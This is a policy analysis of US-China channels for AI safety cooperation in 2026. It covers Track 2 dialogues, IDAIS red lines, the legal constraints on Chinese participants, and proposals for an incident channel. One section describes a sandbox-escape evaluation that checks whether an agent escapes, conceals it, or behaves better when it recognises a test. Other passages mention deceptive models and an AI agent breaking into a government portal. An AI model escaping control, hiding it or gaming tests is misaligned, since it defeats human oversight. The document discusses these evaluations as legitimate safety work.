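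A dialogue's source of funding can affect how officials see its results. The Hong Kong foundation CUSEF supported a dialogue in Beijing that covered AI and nuclear weapons. CUSEF's founder, Tung Chee-hwa, was Hong Kong's first leader after the handover and later held a senior post in a Chinese state advisory body. The University of Texas turned down the foundation's money in 2018 after critics warned of Chinese influence.

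### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Most Track 2 participants know more about policy than about machine learning, but the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading computer scientists, who write a public statement at each meeting. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Tsinghua's Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang started the series in 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

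| Meeting | Main subject | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development | Developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety; red lines that would force the shutdown of a system and all its copies |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | No AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
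| Venice, September 2024 | Safety as a global public good | Agreements between states for emergencies; proof from developers that systems are safe; money for research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives people | Testing before and after release; red lines that others can verify; systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks with AI | Joint prevention by states; protection of critical infrastructure; stronger safeguards and tests for frontier models |

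The scientists also present their statements in person. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that they met senior Chinese officials and company heads the day after the Beijing dialogue, and that the officials were enthusiastic. This is weak evidence of the officials' views, since hosts usually report enthusiasm. In Venice the scientists' audience included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials in Shanghai.

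The Venice proposals were the most detailed. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system would not cross the Beijing red lines, and states could make access to their markets depend on meeting global standards. Such market conditions would let a country enforce the standards without inspectors abroad, but many Chinese readers would see them as more trade restrictions.

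By 2026 the scientists had turned to a more immediate danger. They warned in London that within a year non-state actors with little technical skill would have some of the cyberattack abilities of states, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). A month later Bessent said the purpose of the official talks was to keep powerful models from non-state actors. This shared concern makes the London statement the easiest of the five for officials to use.

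So far the two governments have accepted almost none of the demands. Neither requires developers to shut down a model that deceives them, and developers do not publish figures showing whether they spend a third of their research budgets on safety. Researchers have adopted the idea of red lines more readily, as in the 2025 safety framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.

### Go-betweens and campaigns

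Concordia AI, based in Beijing, helps foreigners and Chinese experts find and understand each other. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement, and *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists him on the steering committee for the 2026 edition of the Singapore research priorities. Concordia also holds a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI, Dawn Song of Berkeley joined a panel there with Shao Jing, who led large-model safety work at the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

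Concordia AI's English newsletter may be its most useful service to Americans who cannot read Chinese. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, its *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* set out what each government had announced and summarised essays by Chinese scholars, noting that these were not official policy. All the essays it chose favoured talks, so a reader could get too optimistic a view of Chinese opinion.

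The Safe AI Forum organises IDAIS. Its head, Fynn Heide, took a delegation to Tsinghua in March 2026, a month before the London meeting. Saad Siddiqui, who also works at the Forum, was lead author on the study of 44 Chinese and American documents.

Ideas also spread between the two countries without organised dialogues. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes how AI Era, a popular account on the Chinese app WeChat, summarised a long essay by Dario Amodei on the dangers of AI the day after he published it in January. The summary was faithful and sympathetic, unlike the official reaction to his later call for a slowdown.

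In September 2025 campaigners released the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations, seeking signatures worldwide and asking governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. The deadline is now less than four weeks away, and governments are far from agreement. The individual signatories include a former UN assistant secretary-general and a member of the European Parliament. The clearest Chinese support for the idea came earlier, when Yao, Zhang, Fu Ying and Xue Lan of Tsinghua signed the Beijing red lines.

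A month later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. The call used "superintelligence" in its older sense of AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, not in the Trump administration's sense. Yao and Zhang signed this too. As famous professors, they can do so without much risk, and their names let American campaigners answer the claim that only Westerners worry. Their signatures do not commit the Chinese government, which has never supported a prohibition.

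### Independent groups under Chinese law

The Chinese people on such lists are mostly professors and a few company heads because China has little room for campaign groups. A Chinese non-profit normally needs a government body or an approved organisation to sponsor it before the civil affairs authorities will register it. The sponsor has to supervise the non-profit and may get into trouble over its mistakes, so few organisations want to sponsor a group that criticises policy. Some groups avoid this requirement by registering as companies. Concordia AI calls itself a social enterprise.

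A law that took effect in 2017 requires foreign non-profit groups working in China either to open an office, which needs a Chinese sponsor and registration with the police, or to find a Chinese partner to file the paperwork for each temporary activity. It also bars them from raising money in China or engaging in political activities, a term the authorities interpret broadly. American organisations therefore need a Chinese host with good official connections for almost any meeting in China, and Tsinghua is an excellent one. Foreign universities that work with Chinese universities follow separate rules.

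China's revised counter-espionage law of 2023 adds to the risk for Chinese participants. It covers documents and data related to "national security and interests" but does not define that phrase. A scholar who tells Americans something unpublished about how the Chinese army uses AI could break the law. This may be one reason the Brookings and CISS teams built their glossary from definitions that governments had already published.

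American groups have far more freedom than Chinese ones, and can lobby Congress and publicly criticize the president's AI policy. Their main difficulties are funding, visas for Chinese guests, and politicians who suspect anyone with Chinese contacts.

### What Chinese participants propose

Three Chinese scholars published proposals in the week of Trump's visit to Beijing. One of them, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, thinks a grand agreement is unrealistic and would start with narrow steps instead. Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* proposes exchanges on how to test models, exercises about AI failures that one side might mistake for attacks, talks on terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents, which the two governments agreed in September to set up. The exercises are the best of the other ideas, because they reveal no secrets and the Brookings series has already shown that they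 work.

Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, wants to build on the 2024 promise that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) would invite Britain, France and Russia to make the same promise, and extend it to other powerful strategic weapons once Track 2 experts have worked out which ones. Officials could also go through each step in a nuclear crisis to find where AI creates a danger. Sun advises against rushing into substantive military talks, which limits how far this could go. In a second essay, *Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities*, Sun argues that the two countries can cooperate in this way without common values if they take some parallel action on the same risks.

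Cai Cuihong of Fudan University gives the clearest account of what China would refuse. In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai (2026) supports exchanges on risk categories, incident reports and attacks on models to find their faults. But Cai argues that China cannot accept another country's test results as an international standard, or tests that require access to a model's parameters, training data or core engineering. The refusal to accept foreign results as a standard matters more, because American testers can already run China's open-weight models. Cai also makes reciprocity a condition, which would be hard for American companies to meet because their strongest models are closed.

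Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cyber specialist, told the Brookings event that diplomats had spent years on norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, but nobody could verify them and governments ended up accusing each other of violations. Lu prefers to start with AI safety because it is more technical. Lu's account supports the case for working on test methods before writing rules about military behaviour.

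### What Americans hear, and what they would do first

Americans in these meetings report growing concern on the Chinese side. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who has worked on military AI, told NPR that Chinese participants now admit that they trail in some areas but say AI is "too important not to have these dialogues". Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University attended several talks in Shanghai and Beijing in summer 2026 and noticed a sense of "shared vulnerability". Edelman has heard Chinese participants say that the technology is moving faster than their government can, an admission he finds significant.

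All three have invested time in these talks, so they probably notice agreement more readily than an opponent would. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, by an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives a slightly different account, from a Chinese colleague who told the analyst that the government was very concerned about AI's disruptive social, cultural and political effects. NPR similarly reports that Americans talk more about cyber weaknesses and losing control of AI, while the Chinese talk more about regime stability and making their own hardware.

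Public statements offer a check on these private impressions. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) searched in English and Chinese for what senior scientists and officials had said about the most extreme dangers. They found experts in both countries who feared AI that improves itself explosively or escapes human control. One difference was that a Chinese security standard, besides warning developers about models that deceive people or copy themselves, told them to suspend users who entered banned content three times in a row.

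Wasil and Durgin looked only for people who acknowledged extreme risks, so their comparison does not measure how common such views were in either country. It is still a useful baseline, because the Chinese statements on losing control of AI came mostly from scientists and technical standards. In July 2026 Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, also selected hopeful statements, but a speech by the president matters more in China than a professor's paper.

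The Americans' proposals are modest and overlap heavily with Xiao's list. At a Brookings discussion in October 2026, Kyle Chan suggested "selective sharing", starting with incidents that are already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted engineers to compare how they test models that behave differently when they detect a test, and how they build environments that such models cannot escape. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a template for now, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported the discussion favourably, which suggests that Beijing finds these steps acceptable.

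### Four objections

A common complaint is that the same few people attend everything. The IDAIS site lists 58 people who signed at least one of its first four statements. Six signed all four, and 21 of the 32 who signed in Shanghai had signed before. Different projects also share members. Eight of the 14 members of the Singapore steering committee have signed an IDAIS statement, and a ninth, Meserole, helped start the Brookings series. Xiao Qian takes part in both the Brookings and National Committee talks.

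Repeated attendance is part of the purpose, since people need time to trust each other, and 11 new names in Shanghai is reasonable. The more serious gap is that the four lists, which include people from Zhipu AI, ByteDance, StepFun and Anthropic, include nobody identified as working for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or DeepSeek. Adding someone from one of these three companies would be more useful than adding another professor.

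Critics also say that Chinese participants cannot depart far from state positions. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong (2026) portrays two Chinese experts who spoke by video at a panel hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders as part of a campaign by Beijing to shape global rules. The essays from May 2026 partly support the critics. Xiao asks Washington for "a shift in mindset", and none of the three scholars criticises a particular Chinese policy. Ryan Hass of Brookings, by contrast, called his own country's preparation for the Geneva talks "shambolic" on a podcast.

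This is a good reason to discount praise for the Chinese government, but not to stop listening. Americans can learn what China might accept from positions that reflect official thinking, such as Cai's refusals. Some statements also go beyond official policy. The Ditchley Park demand that developers spend a third of their research budgets on safety would burden Chinese companies too, and the call to prohibit superintelligence conflicts with the government's emphasis on development. Private exercises reveal more than essays because participants have to react to events for which no ministry has prepared a line.

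A third objection is that talk can replace action. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) summarises the views of American critics who see AI dialogue as a way for China to gain time to catch up. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank in Washington, calls technology dialogues between the countries heavy on process and light on substance. IDAIS fits that description, having issued five statements in under three years with little effect on law.

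But the unofficial talks did not displace anything. No official talks were under way in 2025, so the National Committee's delegates could fairly say that Track 2 was often the only working venue. China could also hardly have caught up through conversations about definitions. Kennedy makes a more limited claim, that the talks buy time and prepare the ground but cannot fill what he calls a vacuum of leadership. The objection would be stronger now if officials used expert talks as an excuse to let their own dialogue lapse.

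The fourth problem is that the Trump administration engages less with these dialogues than earlier administrations did, as some participants told NPR. This may be partly because Kahl served under Biden, and Hass and Edelman worked in Obama's White House, so Trump's officials have little reason to see them as allies. Another possible reason is that the dialogues developed around military and diplomatic questions, while the Treasury now runs the official talks.

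The administration has not cut itself off from dialogue organisers, however. Bessent described his plans for the AI dialogue with China at a National Committee dinner in November. Organisers could be more useful to him by adding bankers, security engineers and former Republican officials to their delegations. Chan pointed out at Brookings that approval from the top matters a great deal in China, and the presidents' agreement in September gives Chinese experts more political cover than they have had for years.

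### Who gains, who pays, who can stop it and what it can deliver

Unofficial dialogues give both governments inexpensive advice and an early look at what the other might accept. Experts gain access and reputation, and the hosts gain standing with officials and donors. China also gets a platform for its views on global governance. The public benefits if an idea from one of these meetings prevents a crisis. KPBS quotes Shanahan crediting years of such talks for the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons.

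Foundations pay most of the cost of unofficial dialogues, which is tiny compared with what AI companies spend. The personal risks fall mainly on Chinese participants, who could lose permission to travel or face questions about what they said. Americans may have to explain their Chinese contacts to Congress, and those contacts may be awkward for anyone who wants a government job. Confidentiality also stops participants from publicly reporting the best arguments they hear.

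The Chinese government could stop nearly all of these dialogues at once by telling universities not to take part. The American government could not do this as easily, but it can refuse visas and ignore the results. A funder or one bad leak can end a single series. Progress is uneven even without interruptions. Hass says that over seven years he has seen several meetings achieve nothing before one suddenly moves ahead.

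Within a year, experts could do some of the work still missing from the official incident channel. The Brookings and CISS teams could run an exercise in which an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese government server, as one did in Australia, and then draft the alert each side would want to receive. They could compile a short glossary of incident terms in both languages and a list of cases that should always prompt a call. IDAIS could invite engineers from OpenAI and DeepSeek to criticise the drafts. The results would not be binding, and they would help only if Bessent's and He Lifeng's staff read them.

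## How the channels help, replace or block one another

An expert dialogue can draft a warning about an AI agent that is out of control, but only officials can send it, and only if a developer has told them what happened. The channels therefore depend on each other, although each one benefits different people and different people can close it.

| Channel | Who gains | Who pays | Who can stop it | What it can deliver within a year |
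|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government talks | Both presidents; the public, if the talks prevent an accident | Governments very little so far; companies, if guardrails took effect | Either president; a crisis over Taiwan | A working incident channel and an exchange of test methods |
| Company contacts | Customers and bystanders, then the developers | Developers, through embarrassment, legal risk and political suspicion | Either government, or the companies themselves | Security contacts, a short incident form, common tests |
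| Academic exchange | Universities, the companies that hire their graduates, safety researchers | Scientists of Chinese descent; universities that have to check partners | Either government in part; nobody completely | Another joint review of the evidence; the same tests run in both countries |
| Unofficial dialogues | Participants and hosts; governments, which get cheap advice | Foundations; Chinese participants, who take personal risks | The Chinese government almost at once; a funder, for one series | Draft alerts, shared terms, crisis exercises |

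A president gets credit for a dialogue on the day he announces it, whether or not anyone later does the work. The official channel therefore tends to produce announcements faster than working arrangements. Kimmel, a former US diplomat who supports the talks, gives other reasons in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* why both governments might want to talk and do nothing. An AI dialogue adds to the list of results from a difficult summit, makes a country look responsible and can delay binding rules.

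Governments also attend talks to study each other. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials think the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this too, which gives them a reason to reveal little.

A developer that admits a failure suffers the consequences immediately, while most of the benefit goes to others, such as hospitals and banks, so without outside pressure companies will report less than the public would want. Academics gain from openness because publications advance their careers, but the scientists most harmed by research restrictions have little say over them. Dialogues survive because they require few resources and commit nobody to anything, but for the same reasons they need another channel to carry out their ideas.

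### How unofficial talks feed official ones

The most specific account of an unofficial channel helping an official one comes from Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council. China had broken off military talks after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. According to KPBS, Beran said that American officials "floated some ideas" at Track 2 meetings about how senior the participants in renewed talks should be and what they should discuss. The officials then returned to formal channels to negotiate. Using Track 2 first helped both sides, because the Chinese could reject an idea without refusing an American request.

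Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restart the military dialogue. Meetings on safety at sea resumed in April 2024, 20 months after they were suspended, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

Beran's account is fairly strong evidence because she took part in the official process and describes a particular step. But she is about to lead the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs Track 2 dialogues, and no Chinese official has publicly given China's account. China had another reason to resume talks. It had objected to US sanctions on its defence minister, Li Shangfu, and it dismissed him a few weeks before the presidents met. The unofficial meetings probably made the negotiation easier, but the talks might have resumed without them.

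Jack Shanahan, the retired general, told NPR that the 2024 promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" on that subject at the Track 2 level. The timing is consistent with his claim, since the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had worked through hypothetical crises involving AI and nuclear weapons for several years before the promise.

It is much harder to show that the dialogues were necessary for the promise. The US had already adopted the rule for its own forces in its 2022 nuclear policy review, and former officials describe years of government effort to persuade China. Both presidents also gave up very little by making the promise. The dialogues may have made the idea familiar in Beijing, which would matter, but Shanahan cited no Chinese official who said so and no earlier draft with the same wording.

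The evidence for a third case is weaker still. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* says the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue helped prepare the Geneva talks of May 2024 but does not explain how. It also describes the talks as being about military AI, although the two governments described a broader discussion.

In all three cases, the people who claim influence took part in unofficial talks or support them. Their accounts are consistent and plausible, but failed attempts rarely get into the news, so nobody knows how many ideas participants proposed for each one that officials used.

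An idea also needs someone to take it to an official. Yaqi Li, a runner-up in a student essay contest, argues in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* that the Americans who attend these dialogues and those who advise Congress on AI strategy work in largely separate professional circles. Li gives the example of the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary, since no procedure brings its definitions to the people who write standards at NIST. Chinese researchers are closer to their government, but this makes Americans wonder whether the researchers' analysis is independent.

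### What filled the gap between Geneva and New York

Official talks on AI lapsed from May 2024 to September 2026, although the presidents made their promise about nuclear weapons during that time. Unofficial channels took over some of the work. Brookings and Tsinghua published the first part of their glossary three months after the Geneva talks and updated it in January 2026. In March 2026 the Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University to compare how the two countries regulate frontier models.

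Experts also worked on subjects that officials later took up. Early in 2026 Brookings published a report on the risks of non-state actors using AI. In May Bessent named those risks as his main concern, though he may never have seen the report, since the subject was already in the news. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January for the official talks to resume, and another Chinese expert, Fu Ying, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in Munich a month later.

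The unofficial groups also kept experience that governments lost. The American office that helped lead the Geneva talks no longer existed after the change of president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept meeting, and when the governments announced new talks, Tsinghua CISS researchers drew on the earlier rounds for a book of analysis.

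Li thinks the research contacts survived because both countries face the same technical risks, no international body like the climate panel exists to assess them, and the researchers form a close professional network. Li adds that private foundations funded the contacts, so no government could cut the budget. Cooperation on climate change, by contrast, relied on the support of top leaders and shrank when Trump withdrew that support in his first term. The funding argument is convincing for American politics, but the Chinese government chose not to end the dialogues, which it could have done by telling universities not to attend.

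Li also writes that research cooperation on AI governance "intensified" during the gap, citing meetings and joint statements. These did become more common, but the share of joint papers at NeurIPS fell slightly from 2024 to 2025. Basic misunderstandings also remained despite the additional meetings. A participant writing in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* was still struck by how differently the two sides understood "AI safety".

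No unofficial group could send an authoritative warning. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal in June 2026, during the gap. If it had broken into a Chinese portal instead, a professor at Brookings could have called a professor at Tsinghua, but neither could have assured China's security services that the US government was not responsible.

### Whether trouble in one channel freezes the others

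After Pelosi visited Taiwan, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change, although climate had nothing to do with Taiwan. Spying accusations in 1999 similarly ended the exchange between nuclear weapons laboratories. In autumn 2026, an accusation of theft, a spy scandal and a new chip rule might have done the same to AI cooperation.

In early September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, and the administration threatened sanctions. The accusation did not stop the official talks. Bessent and He Lifeng discussed an AI alert system on 20 September (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*), and their governments announced the incident channel within a week.

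On 12 November Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia over a relationship with a Chinese businesswoman whom US intelligence reports linked to China's state security ministry. That link is unproven, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry called the allegation a smear, according to Capital FM's *As Trump and Xi meet, China's AI dreams face an unexpected hurdle*. The Star's *Will Nvidia former CEO Jensen Huang’s affair become another ‘spy balloon’ saga* (2026) reported one analyst's warning of a diplomatic freeze like the one that followed a Chinese balloon's flight across the United States in 2023. Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that the scandal had ended the already faint hopes for cooperation on AI safety.

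MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, predicted that the US would tighten its chip controls and that the two governments would keep talking about safety. MacCarthy had co-written a proposal for such talks and had reason to hope for this, but both parts of the prediction came true within a week.

On the day Huang resigned, American politicians, business people and strategists met Chinese officials and scholars in Beijing for a political dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing*, 2026). The US issued its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November, and China threatened countermeasures. The two militaries held their annual maritime safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and Xi asked for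 closer coordination on AI safety while his ministries were protesting the rule.

The leaders had strong reasons to prevent a freeze. The Business Times' *Nvidia fallout puts trade truce to the test as Xi welcomes Trump* (2026) reported that annual trade between the countries was about $500 billion and that the tariff truce was due to expire in January. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that Chinese officials blamed the new curbs on divisions inside the administration, so they wanted to keep Trump on their side. Trump made light of the spying allegation.

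The scandal damaged other channels. Huang had been the most prominent American executive arguing for engagement with China, and his company had defended open-weight models when some in Washington wanted to ban Chinese ones. MacCarthy expected the debate over a ban to resume. Depending on how Congress wrote it, a ban could stop American researchers from testing Chinese models on their own computers, which is the easiest safety work to do without Chinese permission.

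These events are encouraging but do not prove that AI talks can withstand every crisis. The exchange of test methods planned for November would have been stronger evidence than the presidents' friendly words, because officials would have had to prepare and disclose something, but there is no public confirmation that it took place. A scandal about one executive is also a much smaller shock than a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the House or a collision between aircraft. The autumn's events show that a spy scandal need not freeze the talks when both presidents want them, but they are weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis if one president did not want the talks.

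### One control test in five settings

A test of whether an AI agent escapes its operators' control shows what each channel can add. Testers put the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and give it a task it cannot finish there. They leave one weakness through which the agent could reach what looks like the open internet but is a second sealed environment. They record how often the agent gets out, whether it hides this and whether it stops on command. They also vary how realistic the setting looks, because models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test.

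The test might begin as a joint paper by researchers at, for example, Berkeley and Tsinghua. The researchers and their universities would have to agree, and the Chinese side might need approval to send some data abroad. The main risk of a leak is that someone could use the test to train the wrong behaviour. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a test of a model's hacking ability could also help train that ability. Similarly, a developer that rewarded agents for getting out of the sandbox would produce agents better at escaping. The researchers could publish the method with easy examples and keep the harder ones private. They would probably finish the paper but would have trouble testing the strongest closed models, because they would need the developers' permission.

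Developers would then have to use the test on their own models. The American companies that signed the White House accord have a reason to, because they agreed to announce by 31 December 2026 how their controls will "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They also promised an outside auditor by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord does not cover Chinese developers, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and others promised in 2024 to attack their own models to find faults. Each company's management would have to agree to the test. Almost nothing would leak while the results stay in-house, though an employee or auditor could reveal how strong an unreleased model is. Companies would most likely not publish their results, because one whose agent escaped in, say, 3% of runs would not want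 to be the first to report it.

An expert dialogue could settle what the test results mean, such as whether an agent has escaped its sandbox if it reads a file outside it, or only if it copies itself. The hosts, funders and participants would have to agree to the meeting, and Chinese participants would need permission to attend. IAPS, an American think tank, warned in 2024 that Track 2 meetings could spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems. For example, an engineer who explains why a test is too easy might also reveal how to beat a harder one. A more likely difficulty is that the two sides use the same words differently. Kimmel notes that when Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may partly mean technology that foreigners cannot control. The experts could resolve this with two definitions, but they would need engineers from the companies, who rarely attend.

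A standard would have to specify how many test runs are enough. Suppose testers see no escapes in 300 runs. If the agent escapes once in every 100 runs on average, the chance of that result was 5%. If it escapes once in 1,000, the chance was 74%, and testers would need about 3,000 runs to bring it down to 5%. A committee would therefore have to choose the escape rate that matters before the number of runs. The international subcommittee on AI would then have to approve the draft by its usual vote of national members. The standard would reveal few secrets, but developers would learn exactly which test to train for. The most likely problem would be delay, because a standard takes about three years, and by then much more capable agents would have made the original tasks out of date. The committee could keep the procedure fixed and let a smaller group replace the tasks each year.

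The governments can start their exchange without waiting for the standard. Bessent has said he expects the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Bessent and He Lifeng would have to approve the exchange, and the Commerce Department would have to let staff from CAISI, its testing centre, take part. Asia Society found that China has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier models, so CAISI's engineers might have to explain testing methods to diplomats rather than compare them with other engineers.

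Secrecy is a bigger obstacle at this stage. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities, and an agent needs some of the same abilities to escape a sandbox. According to Asia Society, officials reportedly told CAISI in June to pause publication of its evaluations. The two governments would probably describe the method to each other but not share results from unreleased models. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends this fallback, in which officials discuss their general approach to testing if technical details are too risky.

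People could probably share the method of testing for escapes through all five settings, but the most revealing results would stay with the developers. Even so, an official who knew the other country's method could ask much better questions after an incident.

### One controlled channel or several

The usual argument for several channels is that some will survive when others close. As an invented example, suppose a crisis has a 40% chance of closing each of the four channels. If they close independently, the chance of losing all four is under 3%. If there is also a 10% chance that the crisis is so severe that one government orders everyone to stop, the chance of losing all four rises to about 12%, and adding a fifth or sixth channel would barely reduce it. Several channels therefore protect well against a hostile Congress or a nervous university, but poorly against a decision by Xi, whose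 government can close almost all of them from the Chinese side.

The channels also work at different speeds. Two security engineers can deal with a stray AI agent in hours, while a university can spend five years training someone to understand both countries' research, and no single office could do both jobs well.

Critics of parallel channels worry about mixed messages. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Chinese state media treated it as an attempt to hold China back, although Trump rejected the idea. But a single channel can also send mixed messages. Bessent offered to share test methods six days before the government issued a chip rule that his department had helped write.

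A more serious worry is that American negotiators could lose leverage, because they cannot trade safety methods that American companies and professors have already given away. A regular official forum also creates a bargaining risk. Liu (2026) warns in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* that China could use the new Board of Investment to ask for looser restrictions in return for purchases, and it could use an AI dialogue in the same way.

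Sheehan would refuse such trades, because a government that accepts safety work as a concession will do it half-heartedly. Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic talks. That has been harder to recommend since September, because the economic talks and the AI dialogue are now led by the same two men, who would have to agree to keep chips and safety apart. It also makes little sense for the US to withhold methods for preventing accidents, since it would be among the victims of a Chinese accident that crossed borders.

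More contacts also give spies more opportunities, and a single controlled channel is easier to screen. This is a real risk for unreleased models and unpublished training methods. But screening every contact would do little to protect published work, and the nuclear laboratory exchange with China collapsed over a spying scandal even though it was closely supervised.

The best choice of channels probably depends on the message. Warnings and promises need one authoritative channel, because a government that receives three accounts of an accident may believe the worst one. Test methods should be shared through several channels, because they improve when many people criticise them. Results from unreleased models should stay with the developers and their own government unless an incident makes it necessary to share them.

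### Proposals for dividing the work

Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" is one of several proposals for organising this cooperation. Each country would make its own systems safer for its own reasons, and the two would share test methods and information about threats. Official talks would handle the sensitive subjects and Track 2 talks the rest. Sheehan does not expect either side to trust the other's promises, but he thinks each can soon tell from a conversation whether the other has thought seriously about a danger.

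This approach needs a way to decide what to share. Sheehan would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made models 25% safer and 2% more capable. Nobody can measure such percentages reliably, and they can change later. For example, RAND notes that research into how models work internally, done largely for safety, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. A panel of engineers could still sort techniques into rough groups, which would be enough for clear cases such as a sandbox design.

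Kimmel would start with a working group on one or two subjects and ask the public what it should cover. Asking would take little more than a Treasury notice and staff to read the replies, and Washington has already asked for comments on the Board of Trade. Kimmel also polled 13 American contacts on 12 possible subjects. The seven former officials thought that only two had a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair open-source software. The six people from Track 2 and AI safety work were more hopeful about nearly everything. The sample is tiny and Kimmel knew many of the respondents, but the split suggests that people who run dialogues may overestimate what governments will accept. The four areas with the best combined scores for feasibility and value were all about weapons, biosecurity or non-state actors, so a control test might have to come later.

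Li proposes named liaisons between Track 2 participants and the standards bodies, NIST in the US and the TC260 committee in China. Li also wants governments to hire dialogue participants and Congress to invite them to give briefings. The liaisons would cost almost nothing and could pass the glossary to the standards bodies. They would need an American administration willing to treat contact with Chinese experts as a source of information, even though NIST's stated aims include countering authoritarian influence.

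MacCarthy and Carl Schonander want scientists and engineers to join the official talks, with the agenda limited to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, reliability and emergency communication, according to a summary in UDLAP's *How the U.S. and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*. An opinion article in China Daily in November 2025 went further, suggesting that the two countries copy the joint work of American and Soviet nuclear laboratories. Both ideas depend on companies lending their engineers. Before companies agree, their lawyers will want written assurance that technical discussions do not break export or antitrust law.

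Asia Society's plan is the most demanding. Expert bodies would compare evaluations under the supervision of national security officials and diplomats, and the two countries would begin with small measures on cybersecurity and biological misuse. The plan needs each government to put expertise and authority in the same place. In the US, CAISI has the expertise but cannot order a company to do anything, and in April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. The Energy Department offers a better precedent. Its nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting since April 2024, and the agency and Anthropic have built a safeguard that they are sharing with other developers.

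China would have to choose among at least eight ministries, agencies and military bodies with a claim to handle the subject. Asia Society expects the whole arrangement to take at least one or two years to set up, which is most of the time Trump has left in office.
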